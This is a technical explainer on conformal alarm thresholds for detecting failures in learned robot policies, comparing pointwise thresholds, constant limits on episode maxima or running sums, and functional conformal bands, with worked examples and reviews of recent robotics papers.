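# Conformal alarm thresholds for whole robot episodes: constant limits, time-varying bands and sequential tests

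## Why a threshold for one step fails over a whole episode

A conformal alarm threshold is a limit on a robot's failure score, a number that rises as the robot's behaviour looks more like a failure. An engineer calculates the limit from earlier successful attempts at the task so that the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level. The method, conformal prediction, dates from the late 1990s. It is useful in robotics because it works with any score and assumes very little about how the score behaves.

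The robots discussed here run learned policies. A policy determines what a robot does next from what it senses, and a learned policy is a neural network trained to do this from data, usually human demonstrations. Many recent ones are vision-language-action models, which combine a vision-language model pre-trained on internet-scale data with a component that outputs motor commands, so that a person can give the robot its task in words. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, say these models can do dexterous work such as tightening screws and assembling cardboard boxes, but are brittle. A change of lighting, a new texture or a rare combination of objects can make them fail unexpectedly, and the failure may damage equipment or hurt someone.

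Even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested one trained policy on placing a square onto a peg. In some attempts the square slipped out of the gripper, early or late, and in others it ended up tilted on the peg or the robot never picked it up. Nobody can collect examples of every failure in advance, so much of this work sets its thresholds from successes alone.

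An episode (usually called a "rollout" in the robotics literature) is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. At each step, a monitor computes a failure score and raises an alarm if it exceeds the threshold for that step. The scores differ widely between papers. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores how far a short stretch of camera images departs from what a model of successful surgery predicts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores, which measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how widely the policy's proposed actions vary. A threshold can be applied to any numerical score whose high values indicate trouble.

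### Ranking a new episode among old ones

Suppose for the moment that each episode yields a single number, for instance its failure score at step 10. The version of conformal prediction that robot monitors use is split conformal prediction, and it begins by dividing the successful episodes into two groups. One group goes into building the score, for example into training the network that computes it. The other group, the calibration episodes, stays out of that work entirely. Once the score is finished, the engineer runs it on the n calibration episodes, sorts the n values from smallest to largest, and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

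k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the false-alarm probability that the engineer will tolerate. This k-th smallest value is the conformal quantile. With nine calibration episodes and α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is the second-highest of the nine values.

This works because, if the new episode is a success of the same sort as the n calibration episodes, nothing distinguishes it from them except that it came last. When all n + 1 values are sorted, the new episode's value is therefore equally likely to take any rank. Leaving ties aside, each rank from 1 to n + 1 has probability 1/(n + 1).

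Now, the new value exceeds the k-th smallest calibration value exactly when at least k calibration values lie below it, that is, when its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so

P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where the inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the case of nine episodes, a new success triggers an alarm if it ranks ninth or tenth out of ten, which happens with probability 2/10, exactly the 20% that the engineer asked for.

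The argument doesn't require normally distributed scores, a large sample or even a useful score, since pure noise would get the same guarantee. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021) showed in *The Importance of Being a Band* that, without ties, a new value stays within the limit with probability exactly 1 − ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1), where the half-brackets mean rounding down. This probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only make alarms rarer.

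The extra 1 in n + 1 stands for the new episode, and leaving it out matters when calibration episodes are few. With ten of them and α = 0.2 again, the plain 80% point is the eighth smallest value, and a new success exceeds it with probability 3/11, or 27%. The conformal rank is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9 and lowers that probability to 2/11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector built on graphs of the objects in a scene, uses the uncorrected quantile and so treats its error level as approximate. When α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), k exceeds n, the threshold is infinite, and the alarm can never sound.

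The probability is an average over the draw of the calibration episodes as well as over the new episode. A particular set of nine may by chance give a threshold that is too low, and only a larger set makes this less likely.

### What exchangeability asks for

The argument depends on the new episode being "of the same sort" as the calibration episodes. More precisely, the episodes must be exchangeable, which means that reordering the calibration episodes and the new episode would not change their joint distribution. Independent episodes from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Discarding the failures preserves this property, because the successes among exchangeable episodes are also exchangeable.

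The condition applies to episodes, so the steps within an episode can depend on one another and follow any pattern over time. This matters because in practice the steps are dependent and do follow patterns. Römer and colleagues report that their scores vary considerably during an episode and are often lowest at its start.

One way to break exchangeability is to calibrate on the same episodes that trained the score, which an engineer short of data may be tempted to do. A network tends to give lower novelty scores to episodes it has already seen than to new successful ones, so the threshold comes out too low and false alarms increase. Römer and colleagues reused their training episodes for calibration, with 50 successes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They found that this worked well enough, but they acknowledge that their guarantee strictly requires separate sets.

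A change in the robot's surroundings makes a threshold even less reliable. Xu and colleagues calibrated thresholds for a towel-folding robot on ordinary starting conditions, then gave it a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. In a second task, wiping up a spill, they used a green towel, although the training data had only white and grey ones. With the thresholds from ordinary conditions, most of the scores they tested performed worse, and at times the monitor flagged nearly every successful episode. The robot could still succeed in the new conditions, but its successful episodes were often slow or jerky and scored higher than the calibration episodes.

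New tasks raise the same difficulty. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on monitoring vision-language-action models, applies thresholds from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones because successful episodes had similar scores on both. Checking for this similarity is reasonable, and it may well hold for a given robot, but finding it on those tasks doesn't restore the conformal guarantee.

So the guarantee covers successful episodes like those in the calibration set, and it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. Even an infinite threshold, which never raises an alarm, satisfies it. Römer and colleagues state explicitly that their bound concerns recognising successes. Bounding missed failures would require calibrating on failed episodes. Podolinsky and colleagues, who do calibrate on failures, complain that existing guarantees often cover only false alarms.

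### Five per cent at every step

So far each episode has supplied one score, but a real monitor produces a score at every step. The natural extension is to set a separate threshold at each step, equal to the conformal quantile of the calibration scores at that step. This is called a pointwise threshold. The probability that a successful episode exceeds it at a given step, called the pointwise error rate, is at most α.

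If one alarm is enough to stop the robot, an operator cares about the episode-level false-alarm rate, which is the probability of at least one alarm anywhere in a successful episode. *Foresight* (2026), which presents a failure detector for long manipulation tasks, defines its false positive rate this way.

The false alarm rate per episode can be much higher than the rate per step. Suppose that the checks are independent and that each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A successful episode of T steps then has no alarm with probability 0.95^T, so the episode-level rate is 1 − 0.95^T. This is 40% after 10 steps, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. Such a monitor is useless even though the threshold at each step meets the theorem's guarantee.

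Failure scores are not independent from one step to the next. A robot whose camera view is slightly unusual now will probably have a slightly unusual view a moment later. This positive correlation makes false alarms cluster in the same episodes, which lowers the share of episodes with a false alarm. As a crude illustration, if the score changes only every ten steps, 100 steps amount to 10 independent checks, and that share drops from 99.4% to 40%.

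But 40% is still eight times the intended rate, and we can't tell from the pointwise calibration how much the correlation will lower the episode-level rate. We only know that this rate is at least the largest pointwise rate and at most the sum of the pointwise rates. With 100 steps at 5% each, it can be anywhere from 5%, if the same episodes cross the threshold at every step, to 100%. If no episode crosses more than once, 20 steps are enough to reach 100%.

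The same arithmetic applies when several monitors run at once. Huang and colleagues watch a surgical robot through a fixed camera and a wrist camera, each with its own score and threshold. They bound the probability of any alarm during a successful episode at α for each camera separately. A system that halted on an alarm from either camera could therefore halt a successful episode with probability up to 2α.

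### A worked example with nine episodes

In a constructed example, nine successful calibration episodes, A to I, have four steps each. Scores at the third step are high in every episode, as they might be if that step were a difficult grasp. With α = 0.2 the rank is again 8, so the pointwise threshold at each step is the second-highest of the nine scores at that step.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Crosses at |
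|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | – |
| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | step 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | step 2 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | – |
| E | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.8 | – |
| F | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 | – |
| G | 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 | step 4 |
| H | 1.1 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 2.2 | step 3 |
| I | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.6 | – |
| Pointwise threshold | 1.3 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.8 | |

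Sorting the first column gives 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, and the eighth value is 1.3. The eighth values of the other three sorted columns are 2.5, 8.0 and 2.8. An alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, so episode F's score of exactly 1.3 at the first step does not trigger one.

At each step, exactly one of the nine successful episodes (11%) is above the threshold, but it is a different episode each time: B at step 1, C at step 2, H at step 3 and G at step 4. Four of the nine episodes (44%) would therefore have set off the alarm. If the same episode had been the highest at all four steps, only one in nine would have done so. The pointwise method cannot distinguish these two cases because it calibrates each column of the table separately, and counting the episodes that cross the threshold requires whole rows.

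A new successful episode is somewhat more likely to raise a false alarm than this count suggests, because the calibration episodes counted here also helped set the thresholds. By the rank argument, a new success can exceed each threshold with probability up to 20%. If the four checks were independent and each had the full 20% false alarm rate, the rate for the whole episode would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With the same rate per check, it would be 80% if no episode crossed more than one threshold.

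Pooling the steps does not help either. Treating all 36 scores as one calibration set gives a rank of 37 × 0.8 = 29.6, rounded up to 30, so the threshold is the thirtieth smallest score, 5.0. Five episodes (B, D, F, G and H) exceed it, all at the difficult third step. Pooling controls the error at a step picked at random, but the alarms come from the steps where scores tend to be high.

### The gap in simulations and on robots

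Diquigiovanni and colleagues measured the effect on simulated curves. They built a band that ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the sample at each point in time, so about 90% of values should fall inside it at any one point. For each of 500 simulated samples, they then counted how many of 10,000 new curves stayed inside the band from beginning to end.

The share of new curves that the band contained depended heavily on how the curves varied. In one scenario, each curve was a wave fully determined by four random numbers, so its values at different times were closely related. With a sample of 1,998 curves, the band contained 67% of new ones. In another scenario, each curve was a sum of 13 local bumps with independent random heights, and the band contained only 23%. This is consistent with correlation reducing the problem without eliminating it. With only 18 curves, the figures were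 41% and 5%, partly because plain percentiles lack the conformal correction, but even the larger sample left both figures far below 90%. The conformal bands in the same study, which treat each curve as a whole, contained between 89.7% and 91.0% of new curves in every setting.

Römer and colleagues compared three thresholds on five robot manipulation tasks. They used a constant limit, a time-varying band calibrated on whole episodes, and a simpler time-varying threshold that treats each step separately. They define the last of these as a quantile of the calibration scores at each step in the main text, but as a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation in the appendix. Under either definition, their guarantee does not cover this threshold, as they point out.

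Römer and colleagues averaged their results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, using a monitor that raised an alarm only when both of its scores were too high. The constant limit left 87% of successful episodes unflagged, the time-varying band 84%, and the step-by-step threshold only 65%. All three missed their targets, as might be expected when many of the test episodes took place in deliberately altered conditions. Those conditions do not explain why the step-by-step threshold raised more than twice as many false alarms as either of the others. They still chose the step-by-step threshold for their main results because it detected more failures and detected them sooner. That choice is defensible as long as nobody claims that the threshold guarantees a false-alarm rate.

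It is easy to use a one-step threshold by accident. In *Tri-Info*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want a detector whose score stays below the threshold throughout a successful episode, and they cite the whole-curve method of Diquigiovanni and colleagues for calibration. However, the formula they print takes the 1 − α quantile of the successful scores separately at each point in time. The resulting pointwise threshold varies over time and looks like a conformal band on a plot, but it controls the error rate only at each point, not over the whole episode.

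The theorem gives a guarantee for a whole episode when each episode is represented by one number, but the pointwise method uses one number per step. An engineer who wants the whole-episode guarantee can keep the theorem unchanged but must reduce each calibration episode to a single number before ranking. The obvious candidate is the highest score that the episode reaches.

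## Constant thresholds on the highest or accumulated score

Take an episode with scores s₁, …, s_T, let M be the highest of them, and compare every score with the same limit c. If any score exceeds c, then M, which is at least as large, exceeds c too. Conversely, M is itself one of the scores, so if M exceeds c, there is a step at which the score exceeds c. An alarm therefore occurs somewhere in the episode exactly when M > c, and

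P(alarm at any step) = P(M > c).

The ranking argument applies because the right-hand side involves only one number per episode. The engineer records the maximum score in each of the n calibration episodes and sets c to the k-th smallest of these maxima, with k as before. The probability of any alarm during a new successful episode is then at most α, however many steps the episode has.

Römer and colleagues prove this for FIPER, the two-score monitor described above. They first bound the probability of an alarm at any step by the probability that the maximum exceeds the limit, then apply the conformal theorem to the maxima. The bound is enough for the guarantee, but the two probabilities are in fact equal. Without ties, the episode-level false-alarm rate is therefore exactly (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), the same as for a single number.

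Each maximum depends only on its own episode, so exchangeable episodes have exchangeable maxima. The correlation between steps, which made the pointwise threshold's episode-level rate unpredictable, is therefore not a problem here.

At run time the monitor can raise an alarm before the episode ends, because the running maximum, the highest score so far, never falls and first passes c at the first step whose own score passes c. But the calibration episodes must run to their natural end. If a provisional alarm cuts some of them short, their recorded maxima may be too low, and so may the limit.

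The bound also holds under FIPER's rule, which raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their limits at the same step. The action score exceeds its limit at every such step, so the joint alarm can't be more frequent than an alarm on that score alone.

### What the hardest step does to the limit

In the nine-episode example, every episode has its highest score at the difficult third step. The maxima of A to I are 5.0, 6.0, 5.0, 8.0, 4.0, 7.2, 5.5, 9.0 and 4.5. The limit at all four steps is the eighth smallest maximum, 8.0. Only episode H exceeds it, whereas four of the nine exceeded a pointwise threshold. A new successful episode will exceed the limit with the intended probability of 20%.

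Suppose that a new episode scores 1.1, 2.2, 5.2 and 6.0. The first three scores are ordinary for their steps, but the fourth is far above the calibration scores at that step, which were mostly below 3 and never above 3.8. Perhaps the robot grasped the object and then dropped it. The constant limit triggers no alarm, because 6.0 is still below it. To cross the limit, a score at the fourth step would have to be more than twice the largest seen there in a successful episode, and a score at the first step more than five times the largest.

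Römer and colleagues call calibration on the maximum score simple but conservative. It is conservative because the limit is high for steps where scores are normally low, which makes the method miss failures. The false-alarm rate can't be the reason, since it is within 1/(n + 1) of its target. One remedy is to let the limit vary over time. Another is to keep the limit constant and change the score so that problems at those steps are more likely to be detected.

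### Adding the scores up

The simplest change is to compare the limit with the sum of all scores so far. If the scores are never negative, this sum never falls, so its maximum over the episode is its final value, and calibration needs only that value from each successful episode.

The totals for A to I are 10.0, 11.5, 11.5, 13.7, 9.3, 12.2, 12.2, 14.1 and 10.7, and the eighth smallest, 13.7, is the threshold. The new episode's running total reaches 1.1, 3.3, 8.5 and finally 14.5, so it triggers an alarm at the fourth step. The false-alarm guarantee is unchanged.

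*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel. One part of it, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), uses a constant threshold of this kind. STAC monitors diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Such a policy generates a sequence of future actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy then generates a new sequence that overlaps with the rest of the old one. In normal operation the overlapping parts should agree. If the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the overlapping parts will differ.

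At each planning step, STAC draws a batch of action sequences and measures the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the overlapping actions. It uses batches because a policy with several good options may pick a different one each time, which would make comparing single sequences unreliable. STAC then adds up the distances from the start of the episode. Agia and colleagues use the sum because it detects both a policy that is slightly more erratic than usual throughout and one that is inconsistent more often than usual.

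Each task has one limit, the 1 − δ quantile of the final sums, where δ is the tolerated false-alarm probability. The paper's proposition states that the probability that a new successful episode ever exceeds this limit is at most δ. The final sum can be used because the method requires positive distances, so the running total is highest at the end. Some estimators of statistical distance can be negative, and an engineer using one should record the highest running total instead.

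The experiments set δ to 5% and calibrated on 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot pushing a chair. With ten episodes, k would be 11, which exceeds the number of episodes, so no finite limit can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% on the chair task. In 20 test episodes of that task, STAC detected eight of the ten failures and raised one false alarm. On a simulated box-closing task, it detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successes.

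STAC misses failures in which the policy consistently does the wrong thing. In tests made up mainly of such failures, it detected only 44%. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to assess from video of the episode whether the robot is making progress, and it stops the robot if either part gives a warning. This raised detection to 93% and added 7% to the false-alarm rate. The bound of δ applies only to STAC, and Agia and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two can increase false alarms.

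A running total also has its own weakness, since low early scores can keep it below the threshold despite a high score later. If the new episode had begun with 0.8, 1.5 and 4.0, the lowest scores in the calibration set, the same 6.0 at the end would have raised the total to only 12.3 and triggered no alarm. Totals also grow with episode length, so they tend to flag slow episodes.

### Sums over a sliding window

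FIPER adds up only the scores from the last w steps. A window of one step gives the ordinary score, and a window as long as the episode gives the running total. Römer and colleagues chose this windowed sum because policies often recover from a brief oddity, whereas several unfamiliar observations in a row can cause errors that compound.

To calibrate the limit, the engineer again ranks one value from each successful episode, here the largest windowed sum at any step. The final sum is unsuitable because a windowed sum can fall during an episode. With a window of two steps in the nine-episode example, the limit is 10.5. The new episode reaches 5.2 + 6.0 = 11.2 at its last step and triggers the alarm. With the calm start, it would reach only 10.0 and again go undetected. A constant limit is also harder to exceed during the first w − 1 steps, because the window is not yet full and the sum includes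 fewer scores.

Römer and colleagues compared windowed and fully accumulated versions of the STAC score, each with a constant limit on the episode maximum. Accumulation sometimes improved accuracy, but it detected failures much later. It worked best on tasks where failed episodes lasted much longer than successful ones, and they concluded that it detected failures mainly by their length. Such a monitor is of little use if someone has to intervene before the damage is done.

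Their second comparison was between windowed and single-step scores. Without a window, the monitor flagged most successful episodes and detected failures only slightly sooner. However, the comparison used the step-by-step threshold, and some of the drop in false alarms with windows may come from the added correlation between neighbouring windows, which share most of their scores. With a limit on the episode maximum, both versions would have the same false-alarm guarantee in familiar conditions, so any benefit from a window would have to be better detection.

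Longer windows generally made FIPER's predictions more accurate but slower, and no single length suited every score. Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 planning steps and kept the best for each method. The best length was 1 step for their novelty score alone, 15 for STAC and 45 for their action score alone. When the two scores were combined, the best lengths were 25 and 50. They chose these lengths by performance on the evaluation tasks, so the headline results are somewhat optimistic. The longest episode of the chair task had only 22 planning steps, so FIPER's best windows covered the whole episode and its sums were running totals.

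### Three monitors from 2026

Recent monitors have mostly kept the episode maximum and changed the score. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) study policies that turn random noise into actions by moving it in small steps along a learned velocity field. They fine-tune two copies of a policy separately and let one control the robot. The score measures how much the copies' velocities differ along the path from noise to action. The copies should largely agree where the training data determine what to do.

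The constant limit for each task is the 0.9 quantile of the episode maxima, calculated from 20 successful episodes in simulation and 10 on a real robot. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left unflagged, was 72% across two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks, compared with 64% for the best competing score. In the real-robot tests, balanced accuracy was 73% over 152 episodes with unfamiliar objects in the background.

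The monitor left 81% of successes unflagged, compared with the 90% expected from a 0.9 quantile. Changed conditions explain some of the difference, since one benchmark altered the camera view, lighting and other factors. The quantile may also contribute, because the paper describes it as the plain empirical quantile, without the conformal correction. If that description is exact, the false-alarm probability is 18% with ten calibration episodes and 14% with 20.

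Training a second copy of a large policy takes a lot of compute. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) avoid this by adding small random changes to some of the policy's weights. They make four altered versions, give them the same input and starting noise as the original, and measure how much the five proposed action sequences vary. Only the original controls the robot. The score is this variance averaged over the last five planning steps.

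Lee and Har use the conformal rank, so with 50 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, the limit is the second-highest of the episodes' maximum scores. The episodes are five from each of ten tasks, and one limit serves all ten. The 5% false-alarm rate is therefore an average over the tasks, and a task whose successful episodes naturally score high can have a higher rate. Römer and colleagues avoid this by using separate limits, but each limit is based on far fewer episodes.

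Lee and Har chose a constant limit because the robot may work faster or slower in an altered scene, so step 30 of a new episode may not correspond to step 30 of a calibration episode. A time-varying threshold could then compare different phases of the task. They tested the detector on 6,000 simulated episodes with moved objects, changed surroundings or changed object appearance. Balanced accuracy averaged 76%, against 71% for the next-best method, which measures how much the original policy's random samples vary. On a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and was given a black one, the detector's balanced accuracy was 82.5%, lower than the 91% achieved by a simple novelty score.

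Their results also show that a limit can fail under changed conditions even when the score is good. In one set of tests with changed surroundings, the maximum of a score based on distance from familiar data was higher for a random failure than for a random success 95% of the time. Yet balanced accuracy was only 68%, because the limit set from familiar episodes was in the wrong place for the new conditions.

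*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) monitors a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician controls the robot remotely, so the score needs no learned policy. It comes from a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next. The network is trained only on normal episodes and outputs a spread with each prediction. The score is the average spread. Ward and colleagues smooth it over the last 50 values, giving recent ones more weight, and take the maximum over the episode.

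The target was to leave 85% of normal episodes unflagged. The monitor correctly classified 88% of normal episodes and 95% of failures, which were mostly dropped cables, compared with 87% and 91% for the best competing score. The evaluation used 14 normal episodes and nine failures. The normal episodes were split into seven for calibration and seven for testing in 32 different ways, and the percentage classified correctly had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across these splits.

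### Averaging thresholds over repeated splits

Those 32 divisions were also part of the calibration. Each time, Ward and colleagues computed a threshold from a random half of the 14 normal episodes and tested it on the other half. They then averaged the 32 thresholds to depend less on any single draw. The average will usually vary less than a threshold from one split, but the guarantee holds for each threshold separately and doesn't carry over to their average.

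Suppose that 70% of normal episodes have a maximum score of 1, and that the other 30%, in which the robot needs a second grasp, have a maximum of 10. With seven calibration episodes and α = 0.15, each threshold is the highest of the seven maxima. It equals 10 unless none of the seven episodes needed a second grasp, which has probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. A false alarm requires a threshold of 1 and a new episode with a second grasp. For any single split, the false alarm rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.7⁷, or about 2.5%.

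Suppose an engineer averages the thresholds from 32 random halves of 14 episodes. If even one half contains only easy episodes, the average drops below 10, and every episode with a second grasp triggers an alarm. This happens for about 57% of the sets of 14 that the engineer might collect, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.3 × 0.57, or 17%. That exceeds the 15% target, although each of the 32 thresholds meets it comfortably when used alone.

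Real scores rarely fall into two such neat groups, and averaging can also set the limit too high when a few thresholds are very high. Ward and colleagues' accuracies don't show how well a single averaged threshold works, because they appear to be averages over the 32 tests, each with its own threshold. Averaging error rates is harmless, because if each of the 32 rates is at most α in expectation, so is their average.

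The median of the thresholds would be safer than the mean. An episode that exceeds the median exceeds at least half of the thresholds. Since it exceeds each one with probability at most α, it exceeds at least half of them with probability at most 2α. This guarantee is weaker but holds for any distribution of scores. Calibrating once on all 14 episodes gives the full guarantee. The limit is then the thirteenth smallest maximum, which a new normal episode exceeds with probability 2/15, or 13%. The engineer would then have to record more normal episodes to test the monitor.

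## Building a time-varying band from whole score curves

In the nine-episode example, the constant limit missed the failure at the fourth step because the same value, 8.0, had to work for both easy steps and a difficult one. A limit that follows the usual course of the scores can be much lower where scores are normally low. The ranking argument still requires one number per episode. Diquigiovanni and colleagues use the largest distance between the episode's score curve and a typical curve, measured in units that may differ from step to step. Their method is called functional conformal prediction, after "functional data", the statistical term for data made up of whole curves. They developed it for curves of any kind, and robotics researchers later applied it to failure scores.

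### From a curve to a number and back

The engineer first splits the successful episodes at random into two groups, leaving out any that helped to build the score. *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses half of the expert demonstrations to train the detector, some of the rest to determine the shape of the band, and the remainder to set its width.

The first group supplies two curves. The centre, μ_t, is usually the average score at step t. The modulation function, m_t, is a positive number for each step that determines the band's relative width there. The standard deviation of the scores at each step is an obvious choice for m_t.

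The second group contains l episodes, and these are the calibration episodes proper. For each one, the engineer calculates the largest scaled deviation,

D = the maximum over all steps t of |s_t − μ_t| / m_t,

and then takes the conformal quantile q of the l results, with l in place of n in the formula for the rank k. The band runs from μ_t − q·m_t to μ_t + q·m_t.

The proof that a whole curve stays inside this band with the chosen probability is short. Since m_t is positive, D ≤ q holds exactly when |s_t − μ_t| ≤ q·m_t at every step, so

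P(the curve leaves the band at any step) = P(D > q).

Once μ_t and m_t are computed from the first group, the same formula turns each of the l calibration episodes and the new episode into a number. If the episodes are exchangeable, so are these l + 1 numbers, and the ranking argument applies.

Without ties, the probability that a new curve stays inside the band throughout is exactly

1 − ⌊(l + 1)α⌋/(l + 1).

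This is the formula for a single score, with l in place of n. With 18 episodes split evenly and α = 0.1, l is 9 and the coverage is exactly 90%. With 20 episodes, l is 10 and the coverage is 1 − 1/11, or 90.9%. To get exactly 90% here, an engineer could use the tenth smallest deviation with probability 0.9 and the ninth with probability 0.1, which gives a false-alarm probability of 0.9 × 1/11 + 0.1 × 2/11 = 10%. Diquigiovanni and colleagues prove that this kind of randomisation gives exact coverage for every l and α. Few monitors will need it, since the standard version's false-alarm probability is never above α.

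The episodes used to shape the band don't count towards l, which matters when episodes are scarce. A constant limit on the episode maximum can use all 18 episodes for calibration, which allows an α as low as 1/19, or 5.3%, while a band that splits them evenly has only 9 left for calibration and can't go below 1/10, or 10%.

### The nine episodes again

Suppose a separate group of successful episodes gives the centre (1, 2, 5, 2) and the modulation function (0.5, 1, 2, 1) for the four steps. The third step has the highest average and the widest spread. The table shows the scaled deviations of episodes A to I, which are negative where a score is below the centre.

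| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| E | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| G | −0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| H | 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| I | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Upper edge of band | 1.9 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 3.8 | |

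With α = 0.2 the rank is 8, and the eighth smallest of the largest deviations is 1.8. The upper edge is 1 + 1.8 × 0.5 = 1.9 at the first step, and 3.8, 8.6 and 3.8 at the next three. Only episode H crosses it, scoring 9.0 at the third step.

The new episode described earlier had scores of 1.1, 2.2, 5.2 and 6.0. The last score is well above 3.8, so the alarm sounds at the fourth step. The band checks each step's score separately, so the alarm would still sound if the episode had begun with the lowest scores in the calibration set. With that start, the running total and the windowed sum both missed the same failure.

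At the difficult step, however, the band allows scores up to 8.6, while the constant limit allows only 8.0. A failure that scored 8.3 there would exceed the constant limit but not the band. At every step, the band is also higher than the pointwise threshold (1.3, 2.5, 8.0 and 2.8). No choice of centre or modulation function can bring it below those thresholds, because an episode's largest scaled deviation is at least as large as its scaled deviation at any given step, so the quantile of the largest deviations is at least as large as the quantile at that step.

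The constant limit is a band of this type whose centre is zero and whose modulation function is 1 at every step. D is then the episode's highest score, assuming scores are never negative. An engineer who fixes the centre and modulation function in advance doesn't need the first group.

### Three choices of modulation function

Doubling m_t halves every scaled deviation and so halves q, leaving q·m_t unchanged. Only the shape of the modulation function affects the band, and Diquigiovanni and colleagues compare three shapes.

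A constant function makes the band equally wide at every step. In the example, it gives q = 3.0 and an upper edge of (4.0, 5.0, 8.0, 5.0). This edge also catches the failure, so following the centre helps a good deal even with a constant width. But the difficult third step sets the width for all the steps, so a score of 4.5 at the fourth step would not raise an alarm, although no calibration episode exceeded 3.8 there.

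The standard deviation widens the band where the curves in the first group spread out. Diquigiovanni and colleagues tested this on 198 simulated waves whose spread changed over time, aiming for a band that would contain 90% of new curves from start to finish. At any one moment, about 98% of new curves were inside the band, and this share stayed nearly constant over time. With a constant-width band, the share varied a lot because the band was far too wide where the waves came close together.

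Standard deviations react strongly to outliers, so one successful episode in the first group with a huge score at step 30 would widen the band there for every later episode. The third function drops the most extreme curves before measuring the spread. For each curve in the first group, the engineer finds the largest unscaled distance from the centre, then keeps the curves whose distance is no greater than the conformal quantile of these distances. At each step, m_t is the largest distance from the centre among the remaining curves. An R package documented on R-universe offers all three functions as "identity", "st-dev" and "alpha-max".

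The third function drops no curves when the first group is small. For a group of n₁ curves without ties, it drops ⌊(n₁ + 1)α⌋ − 1 of them, if that number is positive. Dropping even one curve therefore requires at least 19 curves at α = 0.1 and 39 at α = 0.05. With fewer, m_t is the outer envelope of all the curves, including outliers.

The function can also be zero at some step, for instance if every episode starts from the same state and gets the same first score. To avoid dividing by zero, Diquigiovanni and colleagues add a small positive constant to the function in such cases. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a monitor that predicts the risk of robot failure, uses the third function and always includes such a constant.

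### What the theorems prove about size

The guarantee holds for any positive modulation function computed from the first group, even a poor one, so the reason to prefer one function over another is a smaller band. Diquigiovanni and colleagues measure a band's size as the area between its two edges. Their Theorems 2 to 4 concern the third function, but two of them apply to a version that has no guarantee because its shape is computed from the calibration curves themselves.

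In that version, the engineer keeps the k calibration curves with the smallest unscaled distances from the centre and draws their envelope. All k curves fit inside it. Each dropped curve goes outside it at its own peak, which is further from the centre than any point of a retained curve. The k-th smallest scaled deviation therefore corresponds exactly to the envelope, so the envelope is the band. A constant band has to be as wide at every step as the envelope is at its widest. It follows that, for a sample of any size, the envelope band is never larger than the constant-width band, and the two are equal in size only if the envelope is flat (Theorem 3).

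Theorem 4 shows that a band with a different shape is strictly larger than the envelope if its shape, rescaled to the same total area as the envelope, is no wider than the envelope at the peaks of the dropped curves. The rescaled shape must be narrower than the envelope somewhere, and a retained curve falls outside it there. The dropped curves also stay outside, so fewer than k curves are inside and the band has to grow. Without the condition on the peaks, another shape can give a smaller band by leaving out different curves.

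To keep the guarantee, the engineer has to compute the same function from the first group instead. Theorem 2 shows that if both groups grow in fixed proportion and the variance of the estimated centre shrinks to zero, the two functions converge to the same limit, and so do their bands. The usable band is therefore no larger than a constant-width band asymptotically, but it may be larger with any finite number of episodes.

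Even asymptotically, the theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage over a constant width. If scores are normally distributed, the largest retained distance at each step approaches the cut-off as the number of curves grows, so the function becomes flat in the limit. Getting close to that limit may take an extremely large number of curves.

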